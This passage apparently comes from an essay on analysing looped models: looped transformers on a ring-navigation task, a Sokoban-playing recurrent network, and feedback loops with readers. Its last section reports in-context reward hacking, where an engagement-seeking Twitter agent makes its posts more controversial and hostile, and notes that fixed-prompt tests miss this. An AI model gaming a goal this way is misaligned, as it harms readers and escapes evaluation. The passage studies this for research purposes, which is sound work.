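A model's first few loops can also be misleading about its later behaviour. Over eight loops, Ouro's attention patterns were nearly as regular as those of the models that settled, and the drift became obvious only later. Analysing one pass through the block would not have revealed it.

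In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) asked what the repetitions achieve. They listed the links of a ring of 16 points in random order and trained small transformers to predict which point comes a given number of steps after another. The looped model ran a block of four layers eight times. The ordinary model had 32 different layers, and so about eight times as many weights. With the same training settings, the looped model learned the task in all five attempts and the ordinary one in none. When the weights changed more slowly during training, the ordinary model succeeded in four attempts out of five, so it could do the task but was harder to train.

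On four-step questions, Sesodia and colleagues could read the intermediate points from the looped model's state one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, they could read nothing beyond the starting point for the first 25 layers, and then all the points appeared between layers 26 and 30. They also copied in the looped model's state from a question with a different starting point, and the results indicated that the model uses the intermediate points to find its answer.

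The same four layers therefore handle early steps in one repetition and later steps in another. A researcher who studied a single repetition could learn what the layers do to the state they receive, but not how far the model had got along the ring.

It is unclear whether large looped models work through problems in this way. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for a literal hidden chain of reasoning mixed. The results of Blayney and colleagues also give some reason for doubt, because a model whose state has stopped changing is not moving on to new steps. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) treats this settling as a chance to save computation, since repetitions near a settled state change very little. But a model might work step by step in the first few repetitions and settle afterwards. This is hard to check on ordinary text, which, unlike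 the ring, does not come with a list of correct intermediate steps to look for.

### Models that act on an environment

The Sokoban network is also part of a loop that runs through the game. Each move changes the board, and the network sees the new board before its next move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's internal plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead, and that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. The layers run three times per move, so a circle of four moves gives the network twelve more runs in which to improve its plan, and leaves the board as it was. An observer could mistake this for a fault, especially as every move carries a small penalty.

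An experimenter can open this outer loop by keeping the board fixed. When researchers showed a network of this design the first view of each level ten times before letting it move, it solved 4.7% more levels. The inner loop can therefore help the network solve levels even while the game isn't responding. Analysing one move would explain why the network stepped left, but would not show that the step was part of a circle or what the circle was for.

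People react to what a language model writes. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described how this can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which a model pursues its goal in a way that causes harmful side effects, without any change to its weights. In one of their examples, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter can look up its earlier posts and make new versions more controversial, which increases both engagement and hostility. They argued that tests on a fixed set of prompts miss this effect because nothing in such a test responds to the model's output.

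A positive feedback loop like this can do a lot of damage through steps that each look harmless. If every version of a post were 10% more hostile than the last, the tenth revision would be about 2.6 times as hostile as the original, and the twentieth about 6.7 times. A researcher who examined the pass that produced any one word, or compared two successive posts, would find only a slight change.

The language model in this example is an embedded subsystem, and the larger mechanism includes the readers. Zednik argues that the mathematics of dynamical systems suits mechanisms whose parts are spread across a brain, a body and an environment, and the same reasoning applies here. An engineer could test whether the readers' reactions make the posts more hostile by showing the agent the same engagement figures whatever it posts. If the posts still became more hostile, something else would have to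 be the cause, such as the model's tendency to exaggerate its own earlier text.
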